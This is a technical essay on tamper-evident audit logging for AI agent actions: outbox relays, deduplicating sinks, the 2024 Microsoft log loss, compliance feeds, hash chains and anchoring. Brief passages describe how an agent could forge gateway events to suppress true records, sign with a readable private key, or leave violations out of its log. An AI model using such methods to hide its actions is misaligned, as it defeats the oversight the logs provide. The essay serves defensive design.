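Some events fail no matter how often the relay sends them, for instance because they are too large. In October 2026, Elastic discovered such a problem in version 9.5 of Elastic Agent, its program for collecting and sending logs. When a server rejected a batch as too large, the new default component dropped the whole batch, including events from unrelated sources. The previous component had split the batch and retried, so it lost nothing.

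A relay should split the batch too. If one event in a batch of 100 is too large, repeated halving isolates it in at most seven rounds. The relay should then move that event to a separate table, alert someone, and continue with the rest. It should do this only for errors specific to the event. If the store rejects the relay's password, every event will fail, so the relay should stop and raise an alarm instead of moving the whole outbox to the separate table.

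By this time, the refund has already been paid. A gateway that waits for the remote store can still refuse the action if the store rejects an oversized intent record, but with an outbox the rejection comes after the action. The gateway should therefore check each record against the store's size and format limits before the local commit, and refuse the call or shorten the record if the record does not fit.

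### The age of the oldest unsent event

WorkOS recommends an alarm on the age of the oldest undelivered row rather than the number of rows waiting. A backlog of 10,000 events may be shrinking quickly, while a single row that has waited four hours barely changes the count. The count still matters for storage. rsyslog's *Diagnose an action backlog or disk queue* tells administrators to note the queue's depth, the time of its oldest item, and whether the queue is growing.

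The alarm must not depend on the relay, because a stopped relay cannot report its own failure. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a background task that delivered Microsoft 365 data to the company's security monitoring service. The task stopped running correctly on 24 January, and engineers fixed it 56 and a half hours later. A separate program could query the shop's outbox every minute and alert someone once a row has waited fifteen minutes. The gateway can also write a test event every few minutes, and the same program can check that it reaches the store. This would detect a relay that marks rows as sent without delivering them, which checking the age of the oldest row would miss.

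### How Microsoft lost its customers' security logs

In September 2024, a stalled sender caused Microsoft to lose security logs that its cloud customers relied on to detect intrusions. Monitoring agents, which are ordinary programs without a language model, collected the logs on each machine and saved them in a durable local cache. A separate component uploaded them, much as a relay empties an outbox.

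According to Microsoft's preliminary incident review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, the failure began when engineers changed the logging service to deal with a limit in it. After the change, agents could receive a rapid series of new upload addresses during an upload. This led to a deadlock, in which parts of the uploading component waited for each other and gradually stopped. The agents kept collecting logs and saving them to the cache, and restarting an agent cleared the deadlock and let it upload the cached logs. But if the cache had filled up before the restart, the agent had already overwritten the oldest data, which was unrecoverable.

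The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* (2024). Two weeks later, engineers began restarting the agents or servers periodically, which only partly helped. CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks* reports that the problems lasted until 3 October for some services. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back a service change and notified all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two affected customers that had not heard from Microsoft. Microsoft later issued a final review, but cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024) shows that only customers' authorised administrators can open it.

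Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* gives dates for the log gaps in eight services, including the sign-in logs of Entra, Microsoft's identity service. All eight gaps began on or after 5 September, the day Microsoft detected the fault, so earlier restarts would probably have saved much of the data. An alarm on the oldest unsent event would have been of limited use here, since Microsoft knew about the fault for two weeks while the caches kept overflowing.

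A fail-closed design would have kept the logs but stopped the services once the caches were full. For Entra, that would have locked customers out of their own systems, and I doubt many would have preferred it. The case for blocking is stronger for Azure Trusted Signing, which signs software so users can check where it came from. Its signing logs were incomplete for almost three weeks, and an unrecorded signature on a malicious program could do lasting harm.

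### When the gateway must block again

Every outbox has a size limit, if only the size of the disk. Microsoft's agents overwrote the oldest data, which loses the records from the start of an outage. The monitoring company Dynatrace describes a component that rejects new records once its storage is full, by default at 600 megabytes. An attacker who can stop the relay and fill the buffer can exploit either policy, erasing the records of his earlier actions under the first or acting unrecorded under the second. A fail-closed gateway therefore has to stop accepting actions when its outbox is full.

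How quickly the outbox fills depends on the rate of new records. At two kilobytes a record, the shop adds about 8 megabytes a day, so a 10-gigabyte outbox would take more than three years to fill. A gateway that writes 1,000 records a second would fill it in 83 minutes.

The shop therefore needs a limit on the age of unsent records more than on the size of the outbox. After a day without delivery, 4,000 records may exist only on the gateway's machine, where reviewers using the audit store can't see them. The shop might block refunds once the oldest unsent record is a day old, while still allowing lookups of public product data. The exact limit depends on how much unreviewed activity the shop can tolerate.

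The gateway should also stop accepting new actions before the outbox is full. If the last free space goes to an intent record, the gateway can pay the refund but has nowhere to record the outcome. Blocking new intent records at 90% of the limit, for example, leaves room for the outcomes of actions already under way.

The relay's retry schedule affects how long the backlog lasts. Microsoft's documentation for its Log Analytics agent describes pauses between retries that grow to 8.5 hours, and a buffer, 100 megabytes by default, that discards its oldest data when full. If the connection returns just after a failed attempt, the agent may wait nearly 8.5 hours to retry. At more than about 3.3 kilobytes of new data a second, even a buffer that starts empty would overflow during one such pause. An audit relay should wait a few minutes at most, with some random variation so that many relays don't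 retry at once.

The relay also needs spare capacity. After an hour's outage at 1,000 events a second, 3.6 million events are waiting. If the relay can send 1,500 a second while new events keep arriving at 1,000, the backlog shrinks by only 500 a second and takes two hours to clear.

An audit relay that gave up on events after a deadline would lose records, just as a size limit does. *El Cronista's Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that during an outage in November 2026, Microsoft extended the retry period for messages in Exchange Online, its mail service, from 24 to 48 hours and found that no business messages were permanently lost. An audit relay should have no deadline and should keep each event in the outbox until the store confirms it or a person decides what to do with it.

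WorkOS suggests a test that takes about twenty minutes: stopping the audit store in a test environment, performing a few actions, restarting the store, and checking that every event arrives. The shop can extend this by setting a very low backlog limit and leaving the audit store off until the outbox reaches that limit. The next refund should then fail with a clear refusal, but the outbox should still accept the outcome of any refund already under way.

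## Why a plain append-only log keeps duplicates, and how a source-idempotent sink removes them

If the confirmation for event a7f1 (the intent to refund $120 on order 4417) gets lost, the relay re-sends the event and a plain append-only log stores the intent twice. A source-idempotent sink stores it only once because it checks for the event's identity before writing.

A source-idempotent sink ends in the same state whether an event arrives once or many times, and it detects repeats by the ID that the source assigned. The term isn't standard. Engineers more often use "idempotent consumer", for any receiver that can process a message repeatedly without changing the result, or "inbox". Codemia's *The Other Half of the Outbox* (2026) describes an inbox as a table of event IDs in the receiver's own database. One transaction inserts the event's ID into that table and makes whatever change the event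 calls for. If the event arrives again, the table rejects the repeated ID and the whole transaction rolls back. In an audit sink, the only change is storing the record, so the log and the inbox can be the same table.

### The definition

Let *S* be the audit records a sink holds, and let apply(*S*, *e*) be the records it holds after processing event *e*. A source-idempotent sink satisfies, for every *S* and *e*,

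apply(apply(*S*, *e*), *e*) = apply(*S*, *e*).

Two deliveries count as the same *e* if they have the same event identity, the pair of source and event ID that the source fixed before the first send. The sink may still count repeats in a separate statistic, since a sudden rise is a useful warning about the network.

Taken literally, this equation is a little too weak, because it covers only a repeat that follows immediately. Imagine a sink that compares each arrival with the last row it wrote. It satisfies the equation, but if it receives a7f1, then c093, then a7f1 again, it stores a7f1 twice. Relays often produce this order, because they go on to other events before they retry. The full requirement is that once the sink has stored *e*, a repeat changes nothing whatever arrived in between. If apply(*S*, *w*) also stands for processing a whole series of events *w*, then

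apply(apply(apply(*S*, *e*), *w*), *e*) = apply(apply(*S*, *e*), *w*).

An empty *w* gives the original equation.

### Appending twice and inserting twice

A plain append fails even the weaker test. Let *L* be a log with *n* entries, and let *L*·*e* be *L* with event *e* added at the end. Appending *e* once gives *L*·*e*, which has *n* + 1 entries, and appending it again gives *L*·*e*·*e*, which has *n* + 2. The two results have different lengths, so they are unequal for every *L* and *e*.

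Now let the sink keep a set of records keyed by identity. When an event arrives, the sink adds its record if the identity is absent and does nothing if it is present. After *e* has arrived once, its identity is in the set. The sink never removes records, so the identity is still there after any series *w*, and a repeat of *e* leaves the set unchanged.

A plain append-only log keeps duplicates because it has no way to write a record only if the record's identity is not already there. People sometimes blame the ban on edits, since nobody can delete the extra row afterwards. But the set in this proof is append-only too, and the proof depends on records never being changed or removed.

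Ghasi's *Audit Service*, a design document from April 2026, describes a log that is both append-only and source-idempotent. The log permits no updates or deletions of audit entries. A unique index covers the ID the source gave each event, and the insert does nothing if that ID already exists. The service acknowledges an event only after the insert succeeds. If the insert fails, the messaging system redelivers the event.

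A plain file can work the same way if an index of identities accompanies it:

1. The sink takes a lock, so that it handles one event at a time, and looks up the identity in the index.
2. If the identity is there, the sink confirms the event and writes nothing.
3. If not, it appends the record, including its identity, to the file and calls fsync.
4. It adds the identity to the index, releases the lock and confirms the event.

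A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves a record that the index does not list, so on restart the sink reads the end of the file and adds any missing identities before it accepts new events. If the sink updated the index first, a crash between the two steps would leave an identity without a record. When the relay sent the event again, the sink would confirm an event it did not have.

### Replay attacks and re-runs

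"Replay" can also refer to a replay attack, in which someone captures a valid message and sends it again so that the receiver acts on it twice. A common defence is a nonce, a value that the receiver accepts once and then rejects as an error. A relay's redelivery looks the same from outside, but the sink should answer it with an ordinary confirmation. Otherwise, the relay will never receive confirmation that the event is safely stored.

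Twilio, which sends events about calls and messages to its customers' systems, asks receivers to return a success code when they discard a duplicate, because otherwise it keeps retrying. The rules for ash_replicant, a library that copies changes from one database into another, forbid using a nonce to decide whether to accept a redelivered message. A source-idempotent sink makes a replay attack on the log pointless, since a copied event adds nothing, but it does not stop a forged event with a new ID.

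Developers also use "replay" to mean running an agent's recorded history through the program again to find a fault. The program uses the recorded answers instead of calling the tools, so it doesn't repeat actions such as refunds. Any audit events it produces describe a new run and need their own source name. If they reused the old identities, the sink would discard them as duplicates.

### Identities that the source did not assign

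Every design depends on recognising copies, but a sink that identifies events by their content can discard a separate event that has the same content as an earlier one. The simplest way to identify content is to hash it, which gives a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the content is the same. If the records hold only the agent, the order and the amount, the two refunds for two damaged lamps have the same fingerprint, and the sink discards the second as a copy of the first.

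Adding the time to the fingerprint helps only partly. Intercom's *Event de-duplication*, from an older version of the company's interface, identifies an event by its application, user, name, creation time and metadata, and recommends a timestamp in whole seconds. Two identical tool calls that an agent makes in parallel could easily fall within the same second and be treated as duplicates. Conversely, if the retry code rebuilds the event with the current time, the copy gets a new fingerprint and the sink stores it again.

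WorkOS derives a key from the event's content if the sender doesn't supply one, but recommends basing the key on the outbox row so that the sender decides what counts as the same event. The row-based key is better because two separate refunds have different rows, and therefore different keys, however similar they look, while every retry of a row carries the same key.

Another method rounds the time to a bucket. Mansoor and colleagues construct the idempotency key for their check-then-retry wrapper as

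*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket).

The formula is for tool calls, but an audit sink that used it for events would have the same problem. Suppose the buckets are five minutes long. A refund request at 14:04:58 falls in the bucket that ends at 14:05:00, and a retry at 14:05:28 falls in the next, so recomputing the key for the retry gives a different value. The algorithm avoids this within one call by computing *k* once and reusing it. The key can still change if the gateway restarts between attempts, or if the agent repeats its request as a new tool call.

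A wider bucket splits fewer retries but merges more genuine actions. If an action starts at a random moment in a bucket of width *w*, a retry after a delay *d* lands in a later bucket with probability *d*/*w*, and a genuine second refund after a gap *g* lands in the same bucket with probability 1 − *g*/*w*, as long as *w* is larger than *d* and *g*. For a retry after 30 seconds and a second lamp refunded after two minutes:

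| Bucket width | Retry gets a new key | Genuine second refund gets the old key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 25% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 97% |
| 1 day | 0.03% | 99.9% |

When duplicates are removed by time bucket, no bucket width makes both missed duplicates and wrongly merged events rare. The problem is worse when a retry comes later than a genuine repeat, which happens whenever the relay catches up after an hour's outage. Any bucket wide enough to hold both copies of the old event would then also merge two refunds made two minutes apart.

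Numbering events as they arrive would not let the sink remove duplicates, because the two copies of a7f1 would get different numbers, say 90,211 and 90,212, and look like different events. Solace, which also sells message brokers, warns that broker-assigned sequence numbers and redelivery flags are local in scope and that receivers should not rely on them to prevent duplicates. It recommends unique identifiers that the producer creates. Arrival numbers are still useful for finding one's place in a log.

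### Removing duplicates when reading

Another option is to leave the copies in the log and let readers ignore them. *Deduping Facet* (2020) suggests that rare duplicates are probably harmless in an application that only computes statistics. Adding up refunds leaves less room for error, but a report still gives the right total if it groups rows by event identity and counts each group once.

This works only if the log stored the identity in every row. Tape's *Fan the journal out*, the documentation of a system that journals agents' runs, shows how easily a design can overlook this. It lists three kinds of sink and, for two of them, names the field the receiver can use to identify a repeat. For the third, a log sink intended for tests, demos and "an audit tap", the entry is "n/a". If Tape's relay crashes after publishing a journal entry but before saving its place, it publishes the entry again.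 A log sink that only appends would then contain the entry twice, and if its lines omit the run and sequence numbers, a reader can't tell whether the second line is a repeat or a separate event.

Every reader also has to apply the rule. The shop may have a monthly refund report, an alert on large refunds, an investigator's search tool and a spreadsheet made for a single audit. If one of them counts rows instead of identities, it will give wrong results without an error, and only on days when the network was bad. The log store can reduce this risk by giving most users a view without duplicates instead of access to the raw rows. This is probably the best option for a log that already contains copies, especially if each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, because removing a row would then break the sequence.

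### Source and ID

CloudEvents, a vendor-neutral specification for describing events, has a usable rule for identifying them. Every event must have a `source`, which names the context it came from, and an `id`. Producers must make the pair unique for each distinct event, and consumers may assume that events with the same pair are duplicates. The source is needed because two gateways that each number their own events will both use the ID 811 for different events. Producers that share a source name must coordinate their IDs.

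The CloudEvents specification allows a producer to reuse an event's ID when re-sending it after a network error, but doesn't require it. The re-sent event "MAY have the same `id`". A producer that assigned a new ID to every retry would therefore still comply, and no sink could recognise the copies. The shop needs a stricter rule, under which the gateway should create the ID in the transaction that writes the outbox row and the relay should only copy it. Software outside the producer can't easily check that retries keep the same ID. The CloudEvents library for JavaScript, for example, declares `source` and `id` as required text, which ensures that an ID exists but not that a retry reuses it.

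An ID must identify the event, not the thing the event is about. Codemia warns that a sink that uses an order number as its key will merge "OrderPlaced" and "OrderShipped". In the refund example, a sink that used the operation ID as its key would store the intent record and discard the outcome record as a repeat, so every refund would look like an open item.

In a PostgreSQL database, the whole sink can be one table and one statement:

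```sql
CREATE TABLE audit_log (
  source      text  NOT NULL,
  event_id    text  NOT NULL,
  fingerprint bytea NOT NULL,
  record      jsonb NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (source, event_id)
);

INSERT INTO audit_log (source, event_id, fingerprint, record)
VALUES ($1, $2, $3, $4)
ON CONFLICT (source, event_id) DO NOTHING;
```

The primary key is a unique index on the identity. The statement inserts one row for a new event and none for a repeat, and the sink confirms the event in both cases. To keep the table append-only, the administrator gives the sink's database account permission to insert and read rows but not to update or delete them. Ghasi's index covers only the event ID, which is safe as long as no two producers use the same ID.

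Tape identifies each entry by a run ID, which serves as the source, and a sequence number. Entry 42 of run r-1234 is `r-1234/42`. Tape sends this value in a header of each request, and the receiver must use it to discard repeats. Sequence numbers also let a reader notice gaps, such as when entries 41 and 43 have arrived but 42 has not. Tape treats any response in the 400 range as a permanent failure. If a sink answered a repeat with "409 Conflict", as many web developers would think correct, Tape would treat a stored event as undeliverable.

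### Crashes and simultaneous deliveries

Twilio advises its customers to check whether they have already seen an event's ID, discard the event if they have, and otherwise store the ID. If the check and the store are separate steps, duplicates can still get through. Suppose the relay times out and re-sends a7f1 while another copy of the sink is still processing the first request. Both copies look for a7f1, neither finds it, and both store the record. This only happens with bad timing, but an overloaded store that responds slowly regularly causes it.

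A crash between storing an event's ID and storing its record can also lose or duplicate the record, depending on which the sink stores first. If it stores the ID first, it will discard the redelivered event as a repeat and never store the record. If it stores the record first, it can store a second copy when the event is redelivered. Cratis' *Delivery identity*, written for developers who use that project's event store, shows a more harmful form of this duplication. Its sample code checks for a receipt, charges a customer, and then saves the receipt. According to a comment in the code, a crash before the save can repeat the charge.

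Cratis recommends making the receipt atomic with the effect where possible. An audit sink can always do this, because the record and its identity go into one row. The database checks the identity and writes the row in a single operation. If two copies of a7f1 arrive together, PostgreSQL makes the second insert wait until the first transaction ends. The second insert then does nothing if the first committed, or adds the row if the first rolled back. If the sink crashes after the commit but before the confirmation, the relay sends the event again, the insert does nothing, and the sink confirms the event.

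Some teams instead keep recent IDs in a fast in-memory store such as Redis. Codemia points out that this store does not share a transaction with the main database, so it is suitable only where the write is safe to repeat. If the database also has a unique index, the store can save work by catching most repeats early, as long as each ID is added only after its record commits. Without the index, records can again be lost or duplicated.

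### Late events and the highest number seen

A sink that receives numbered events could save space by remembering only the highest number from each source and discarding anything at or below it. This works only if each source's events arrive in order. If event 812 arrives before 811, the sink discards 811 but still confirms receipt, so the relay marks it as sent. Event 811 is then lost without either side reporting an error.

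Tape preserves the order within a run by sending webhook requests one after another and by using an ordering key in its publish-subscribe sink. The highest-number rule would be safe as long as every stage kept that order. But a relay breaks the order if it follows the advice to set aside an event that is too large and carry on with the rest. If someone repairs event 42 and sends it a day later, when the sink has already received event 900, the rule would make the sink discard event 42 as a duplicate.

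A compact version tolerates late events. For each run, the sink stores the highest number up to which it has every entry, plus the individual numbers it has received above that. If entries 1 to 40, 42 and 43 have arrived, it stores 40 and the set {42, 43}. When 41 arrives, the sink replaces all of this with 43. If the source skips a number, for example because a transaction rolled back, the count can't advance past the gap until the source declares that number unused. A sink that keeps every record has little need for this, because its rows already contain the identities.

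### How long to keep identities

The proof that a repeat changes nothing assumed that identities never leave the set. Many systems delete them after a while to save space, and a sink's deduplication window is how long it can still detect a repeat. Codemia describes how a short window lets duplicates reappear weeks later, when someone restarts a consumer from an old position. It recommends a window as long as the longest replay anyone will actually perform.

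ash_replicant enforces this for some of its routes. An operator who sends messages through a sink that mirrors current data has to declare the longest outage or replay that the system supports, and the software refuses to start if any route keeps its identities for less time. Routes that write to an append-only log need no such declaration, because they remove duplicates "structurally", which presumably means that the identity stays in the log with the entry.

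I think an audit sink's window should last as long as the record itself. The relay has no deadline, so it could resend a record after any shorter window had closed. The storage needed is usually small. The shop's 4,000 records a day come to about 10 million in seven years, and at an assumed 100 bytes per index entry, their identities take up about a gigabyte.

A gateway that writes 1,000 records a second produces 31.5 billion a year, and the same index would grow by about three terabytes annually. At that size a team will want to partition the table by date, but in PostgreSQL a unique index on a partitioned table has to include the column that determines the partition. If that column is the arrival time, a copy that arrives just after the end of the month goes into a different partition and is accepted as a new record. Partitioning by the timestamp that the gateway wrote into the event avoids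 this problem, because the timestamp is the same in every copy.

If the sink has a deduplication window, it should not store or discard an event older than the window until someone has searched the archive for the event's identity. It can set the event aside in the meantime. Deleting records at the end of their retention period creates the same problem, since an old outbox backup could resend them. The sink can keep each record's identity for some time after deleting its content.

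### One identity, two contents

Different events can be given the same ID by mistake, so an event whose ID is already recorded is not always a copy. Snowplow makes software that collects data about website visitors. Its *Dealing with duplicate event IDs* (2015) reports that users often noticed events with the same ID. Snowplow's pipeline sometimes duplicated events itself, but the cause was often in the client's environment, which Snowplow didn't control.

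An agent's gateway could produce such events if its database breaks and an administrator restores yesterday's backup. The counter goes back to yesterday's value, so new events receive numbers that the sink has already recorded. With a bare insert-or-ignore, the sink discards all of these events but still confirms them. An alarm on unsent events won't detect the resulting gap in the log, because the outbox is empty.

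For this reason, the table above has a fingerprint column. When an insert does nothing, the sink compares the stored fingerprint with the new one. If they match, the event is a duplicate. If they differ, the sink keeps the existing record, stores the new event in a separate table and raises an alarm. It can confirm the event to a relay once the new event is on disk in that table. A gateway waiting to pay a refund should get a refusal instead, because the store has not accepted its intent record.

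The fingerprint should cover only the values that the source fixed. If it includes the time of sending or the number of attempts, every replay will set off the alarm. The same happens if a program rebuilds the JSON with its fields in a different order, so the relay should send the exact bytes that the gateway stored in the outbox. ash_replicant computes its fingerprints with a secret key, and operators must keep old keys after introducing a new one, because a message first sent under an old key may arrive again.

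Overwriting the old record with the new one would also pass the formal test, since writing the same content twice leaves the same row. But it would let a later event erase an earlier one, which an audit log is meant to prevent. A later outcome record, such as "succeeded" after "unknown", therefore needs its own event ID.

An agent can also exploit insert-or-ignore if it can submit events in the gateway's name and guess the next ID, which is easy when IDs are sequential. It sends a harmless record first, and the sink then ignores the true one as a duplicate. The sink should therefore check the sender's credentials against the source name before it looks at the ID. If an attack still succeeds, comparing the two records' fingerprints at least raises an alarm.

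### Anthropic's Activity Feed

A business that collects an AI company's audit feed faces the same choices. Anthropic's Activity Feed, for example, lists sign-ins, chats, file uploads and administrative changes in a customer's organisation. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* tells developers to treat the feed as at-least-once and to remove duplicates by each activity's `id`. A correct pass through the feed returns every activity at least once, but a retry after a partial failure can return some of them again.

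A collector can read the feed in time windows, say an hour at a time. Even if each window begins exactly where the last one ended, the collector misses any activity that enters the index after its window has closed. Anthropic's remedy is to overlap the windows by a few minutes or to query old windows again periodically. Either way, the collector fetches many activities twice and depends on the `id` to discard the extra copies.

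The alternative is a cursor, a value that marks a position in the feed. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* (June 2026 version) explains that a cursor remains valid after a failed request, and that a collector should move to the next cursor only after storing the page it has read. The relay likewise sends an event before marking it. Anthropic's sample loop saves the cursor only once, after the last page. If a collector running this loop with 5,000 activities per page crashes while reading the eleventh page, it will fetch the first ten again. This adds 50,000 duplicate lines if the collector appends to a file, but no duplicates if it inserts activities by `id`.

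Content does not reliably identify an activity in this feed. As Anthropic notes in a later version of that page, the feed records a "viewed" activity each time an app loads a chat and does not merge repeated loads. If a user loads the same chat twice, the feed records two activities with different IDs, and a collector that deduplicated by user and chat would lose one.

The version of the interface for US government customers produces repeats even when nothing fails. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, a typical collector stores the timestamp of the newest event it has received and uses it as the lower limit of its next request. That limit is inclusive, so the same event is returned again. If the last event of the week is a sign-out at 18:00 on Friday and the collector runs every five minutes, it will fetch that sign-out another 744 times by 08:00 on Monday. An exclusive limit would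 prevent this, but it could miss another event with the same timestamp. Anthropic points out that event IDs are stable and unique, so a collector can safely overlap its requests if it checks the IDs.

### OpenAI's log files

A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes its compliance logs as immutable JSONL files, each covering a window of time. A quickstart from OpenAI (2025) includes a script that lists the files after a given time, downloads each one and prints its lines without checking for duplicates. The examples redirect the output to a file with `>`, which overwrites any existing contents.

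An operator who wants to keep a history will probably change `>` to `>>`, which adds to the end of the file. Suppose, to keep the example small, that OpenAI produces one file a day, and that the operator's job runs every morning and asks for the last two days, so that one missed run does no harm:

| Morning | Files downloaded | Contents of the output with `>` | Contents of the output with `>>` |
|---|---|---|---|
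| Tuesday | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Wednesday | B, C | B, C | A, B, B, C |
| Thursday | C, D | C, D | A, B, B, C, C, D |

With `>>`, every file except the oldest and the newest appears twice in the output. After 30 runs, at 1,000 events a file, the output has 60,000 lines for 31,000 events. Rerunning the script after a failure adds more duplicates. The script stops at the first error, so if it fails on the sixtieth of a hundred files, the output already contains 59, and a second run from the same starting time appends them again. The plain append creates all these duplicates in the customer's copy, while OpenAI's files stay unchanged.

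With `>`, the operator avoids duplicates but loses file A on Wednesday. According to Elastic, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, so nobody can download file A again after a month.

Elastic's own collector resumes from the end time of the last file it read, which Elastic claims prevents gaps and duplicates. That should hold when runs end normally. But if the collector crashes after storing a file's events and before saving its position, it will read the file again. Whether this creates duplicates depends on how the store identifies each event.

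Since the files are immutable, the operator can use OpenAI's file IDs to avoid duplicates. The job saves each download under a temporary name and renames it to its file ID when the download is complete, so downloading file B twice leaves one file B. To load the events into a database, the operator can identify each line by its file ID and line number, which never change. This detects every repeated download, but not an event that OpenAI wrote into two files.

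The two feeds need different deduplication windows. OpenAI's feed can return an event for about a month. Anthropic keeps activities for six years, so a company that rebuilds its archive in the fifth year will receive activities from the first year again, with their original IDs.

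## Signing: what a signature or hash chain proves

A source-idempotent sink stores each event once, and its database account has no permission to change a row. But an administrator can grant that permission, change the $120 refund on order 4417 to $20, and then revoke the permission. Signatures and hash chains let a reader detect such an edit, but do not prevent it.

Signatures and hash chains both depend on a cryptographic hash function, which computes the kind of fingerprint that the sink already uses to compare events. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody is known to have found two texts that share one. If an accountant noted the fingerprint of the refund record last year, computing it again today will show whether the record has changed. A fingerprint stored next to the record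 proves little, because whoever edits the record can also replace the fingerprint.

With a digital signature, nobody has to keep every fingerprint somewhere safe. The gateway has two keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. It computes the signature from the record and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record, but only the holder of the private key can produce a matching signature. If the administrator changes $120 to $20 in the record, the check fails.

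A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key and that the content has not changed since it was signed. It identifies the key, not the person or program that used it, so an agent that can read the gateway's private key from a file can sign as the gateway. Signing each record separately does not protect the log as a whole, because the administrator can delete or reorder records without invalidating the remaining signatures.

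### A chain of three records

A hash chain protects the order of the records because each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it. SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by seven, adds three times the order number, adds the amount in dollars, and keeps the last three digits. The first record uses 0 as its previous fingerprint.

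| Record | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 on order 4417 | 0 | 0 + 13,251 + 120 = 13,371 | 371 |
| 2 | $45 on order 4420 | 371 | 2,597 + 13,260 + 45 = 15,902 | 902 |
| 3 | $80 on order 4431 | 902 | 6,314 + 13,293 + 80 = 19,687 | 687 |

The last fingerprint, 687, is the head of the chain. If someone changes the first refund to $20, the fingerprint of record 1 becomes 271, but record 2 still contains 371, and a reader who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. If someone deletes record 2, record 3 still contains 902 but now follows record 1, whose fingerprint is 371. Swapping records 2 and 3 also breaks the links.

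Someone who can edit the whole file can repair the chain by recomputing the fingerprints. After the change to $20, recomputing gives 202 for record 2 and 787 for record 3, and every link matches again. The head has changed from 687 to 787, so only someone who kept the old head can detect the edit. If the gateway also signs each record together with the previous record's fingerprint, only someone with the signing key can repair the chain.

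The toy function offers no security. A refund of $123 on order 4416 also gives 371, so an editor could substitute that record for the first one without breaking anything.

### False, missing and cut-off records

| What the reader has | Proves who held the key | Content unchanged | Order unchanged | End not cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record's fingerprint, kept elsewhere | No | Yes | No | No |
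| A signature on each record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An unsigned chain | No | Only if the editor did not recompute it | Only if the editor did not recompute it | No |
| A chain of signed records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An unsigned chain whose head an outsider holds | No | Up to that head | Up to that head | Up to that head |

A signature or hash chain does not prove that a record was true when the gateway wrote it. If the gateway signs "refunded $120" and the payment service then declines the request, the log contains a signed record of a refund that never happened. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a record can pass every integrity check and still be false.

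*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that links each claim in an agent's answer to a source passage and to the run that produced it. The researchers damaged 16 valid certificates in nine ways, such as altering a quotation or reordering events, and the verifier rejected all 144 damaged versions. But it accepted all 16 claims designed to defeat its test of whether the source supports the claim, which mostly counts shared words. The researchers expected this result, which is why they keep the integrity check separate from the question of support. A false entry from the program that records the run would also pass, because the design assumes that program is reliable.

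Signatures and hash chains also don't prove that the gateway recorded every action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's log can look the same whether or not it omits a violation, so checking the log alone can't reveal the omission. Finding it requires independent records of what happened.

The last column of the table covers truncation. If someone removes record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain with head 902, and nothing in them shows that a third record existed.

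### Publishing the head

Someone outside the operator's control has to hold a recent head of the chain to expose truncation. halo-record, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, chains an agent's actions in this way. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) explains that an operator could delete a whole day of records and recompute the chain without leaving an inconsistency. The remedy is a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the head, but it proves nothing to a customer if the operator runs it. This argument holds, although Kuan has an interest in it because he intends to fund the project with a hosted witness service.

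In the example, the witness has stored "3 records, head 687". A log with two records and the head 902 is too short. If the log has since grown to 500 records, the reader recomputes the hash chain over the first three and checks that the head is still 687.

A timestamping authority can also help by adding the time to a fingerprint and signing both, which proves that the fingerprint existed by then. If the shop has the head timestamped every hour, nobody can insert a record in November and claim that it was there in June. Timestamps are weaker against truncation. The authority returns them to whoever asked, so an operator who cuts off the last day's records can also throw away that day's timestamps. The shop should therefore send each timestamp to its accountant, or at least request them on a fixed schedule so that a missing hour stands out.

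Whatever the method, records written since the last publication have no protection against truncation. At the shop's 4,000 records a day, hourly publication leaves up to about 167 records exposed.

### Agent Flight Recorder

For disputes between two companies that have never agreed on a witness, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes the heads on a public blockchain. This is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single party can rewrite.

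The recorder chains its events and groups them into batches, of 100 in the main test. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree: it hashes every event record, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, remains. It then links the batches by computing

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Publishing *R*ₜ on the blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous value, anchors the batch. No event data leaves the company. If someone later deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer no longer matches.

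With the tree, an auditor can check one refund in a batch of 100 events without seeing the other 99. The auditor needs one neighbouring fingerprint per level, which is seven fingerprints, or 224 bytes.

When the number of events in a batch is not a power of two, the prototype repeats the last event to fill the tree. The batches *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* therefore have the same root, so the root alone can't show whether *c* appears once or twice. The sequence number in each record resolves this, because a real fourth event would have the next number.

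Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the changes to the final record because no record follows it. With the Merkle roots, the verifier detected every change. It could detect a fork, a second internally consistent history, only by comparing it with the anchored roots. The tests were single deterministic runs, so the 100% detection rates show that the construction works as designed, not how well it would perform against a real intruder. Detecting that an intruder has cut off the end of the log still requires copies on another machine.

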